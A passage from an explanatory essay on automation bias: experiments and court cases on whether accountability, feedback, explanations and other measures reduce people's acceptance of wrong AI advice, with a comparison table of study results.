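In another flight-simulator experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. It therefore seems to matter what people are accountable for. An official who is accountable only for the number of cases closed each day has a reason to accept the computer's advice without checking it.

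Outside the laboratory, some people have accepted AI errors even when they were accountable for the work. Blanchard and colleagues describe courts in several jurisdictions that have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations an AI had made up. The lawyers were already responsible for what they filed, and the courts treated the false citations as a failure to verify, not as an excusable fault in the tool. These cases can't show how well the threat of punishment works, because they leave out the lawyers who checked for fear of it.

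Courts can also hold the supplier responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity. It held the airline responsible even though the right information was elsewhere on its website. Such rulings give companies a reason to prevent errors instead of leaving customers to find them. They may help people like Chloe, who feel no doubt, more than any measure that relies on them to check.

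### The measures beside self-monitoring

None of the experiments in the table included a group that monitored its own feelings, so self-monitoring can't be compared directly with the other measures. The tasks also differed too much for the measures to be ranked by how much they changed the results. Each arrow runs from the result without the measure to the result with it, and a dash means there is no figure to compare.

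| Measure | Experiment | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Time or annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay with feedback** | Shaw and Nave | 80.0% → 57.7% | 87.6% → 92.2% | 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer |
| **Answering first, waiting or asking for advice** | Buçinca and colleagues | 64% → 48% | About 72% → 67% answered correctly | Up to 30 seconds' wait; more complex |
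| **Answering first** | Everett and colleagues | – | Score of 85% → 82%, not significant | 57 seconds more per case, not significant |
| **Obstacles in the chat** | Chen and Gero | – | – | More time and workload |
| **Explanation** | Kim and colleagues | 78.2% → 82.8% | 67.2% → 78.2% | Up to 10 seconds more |
| **Sources** | Kim and colleagues | 78.2% → 68.2% | 67.2% → 73.4% | 11 to 30 seconds more |
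| **Passages instead of the whole article** | Irons and colleagues | About 26% → 19% | About 91% → 84% | 13 seconds less |
| **Reminder to verify (logic problems)** | Bo and colleagues | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% | Little extra time |
| **Highlighting (logic problems)** | Bo and colleagues | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% | More time; lower ratings |
| **Seeing failures in training** | Bahner and colleagues | More checking | – | Training time |
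| **Accountability** | Skitka and colleagues | Fewer errors | – | – |
| **Watching for relief or the urge to stop** | No published trial | – | – | – |
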